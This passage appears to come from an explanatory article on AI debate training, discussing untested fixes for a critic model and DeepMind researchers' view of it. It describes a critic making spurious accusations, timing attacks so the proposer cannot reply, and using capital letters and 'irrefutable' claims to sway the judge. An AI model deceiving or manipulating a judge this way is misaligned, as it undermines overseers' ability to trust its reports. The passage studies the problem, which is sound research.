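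The July team proposed two other repairs and tested neither. One would heavily penalise the critic if the proposer could show that a criticism was spurious. Someone would still have to decide whether the proposer had shown this, and a judge who believes the criticism may not believe the defence. The penalty might also discourage a critic from speaking up about a real mistake that they suspect but can't prove.

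The other is to have both debaters write their final statements at the same time. The critic could then no longer tailor its last attack to the proposer's final statement. But it could still agree at first and save its accusation for its own final statement, when the proposer could not answer. To stop this, judges would also have to ignore new accusations in final statements, as competitive debaters already expect them to.

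Google DeepMind's researchers tolerate some of this behaviour. They use only the proposer's first answer after training, and they compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, so it may lie as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers. They still regard the critic's capital letters and claims of "irrefutable" flaws as a problem, since a critic that can win this way has less incentive to look for mistakes.
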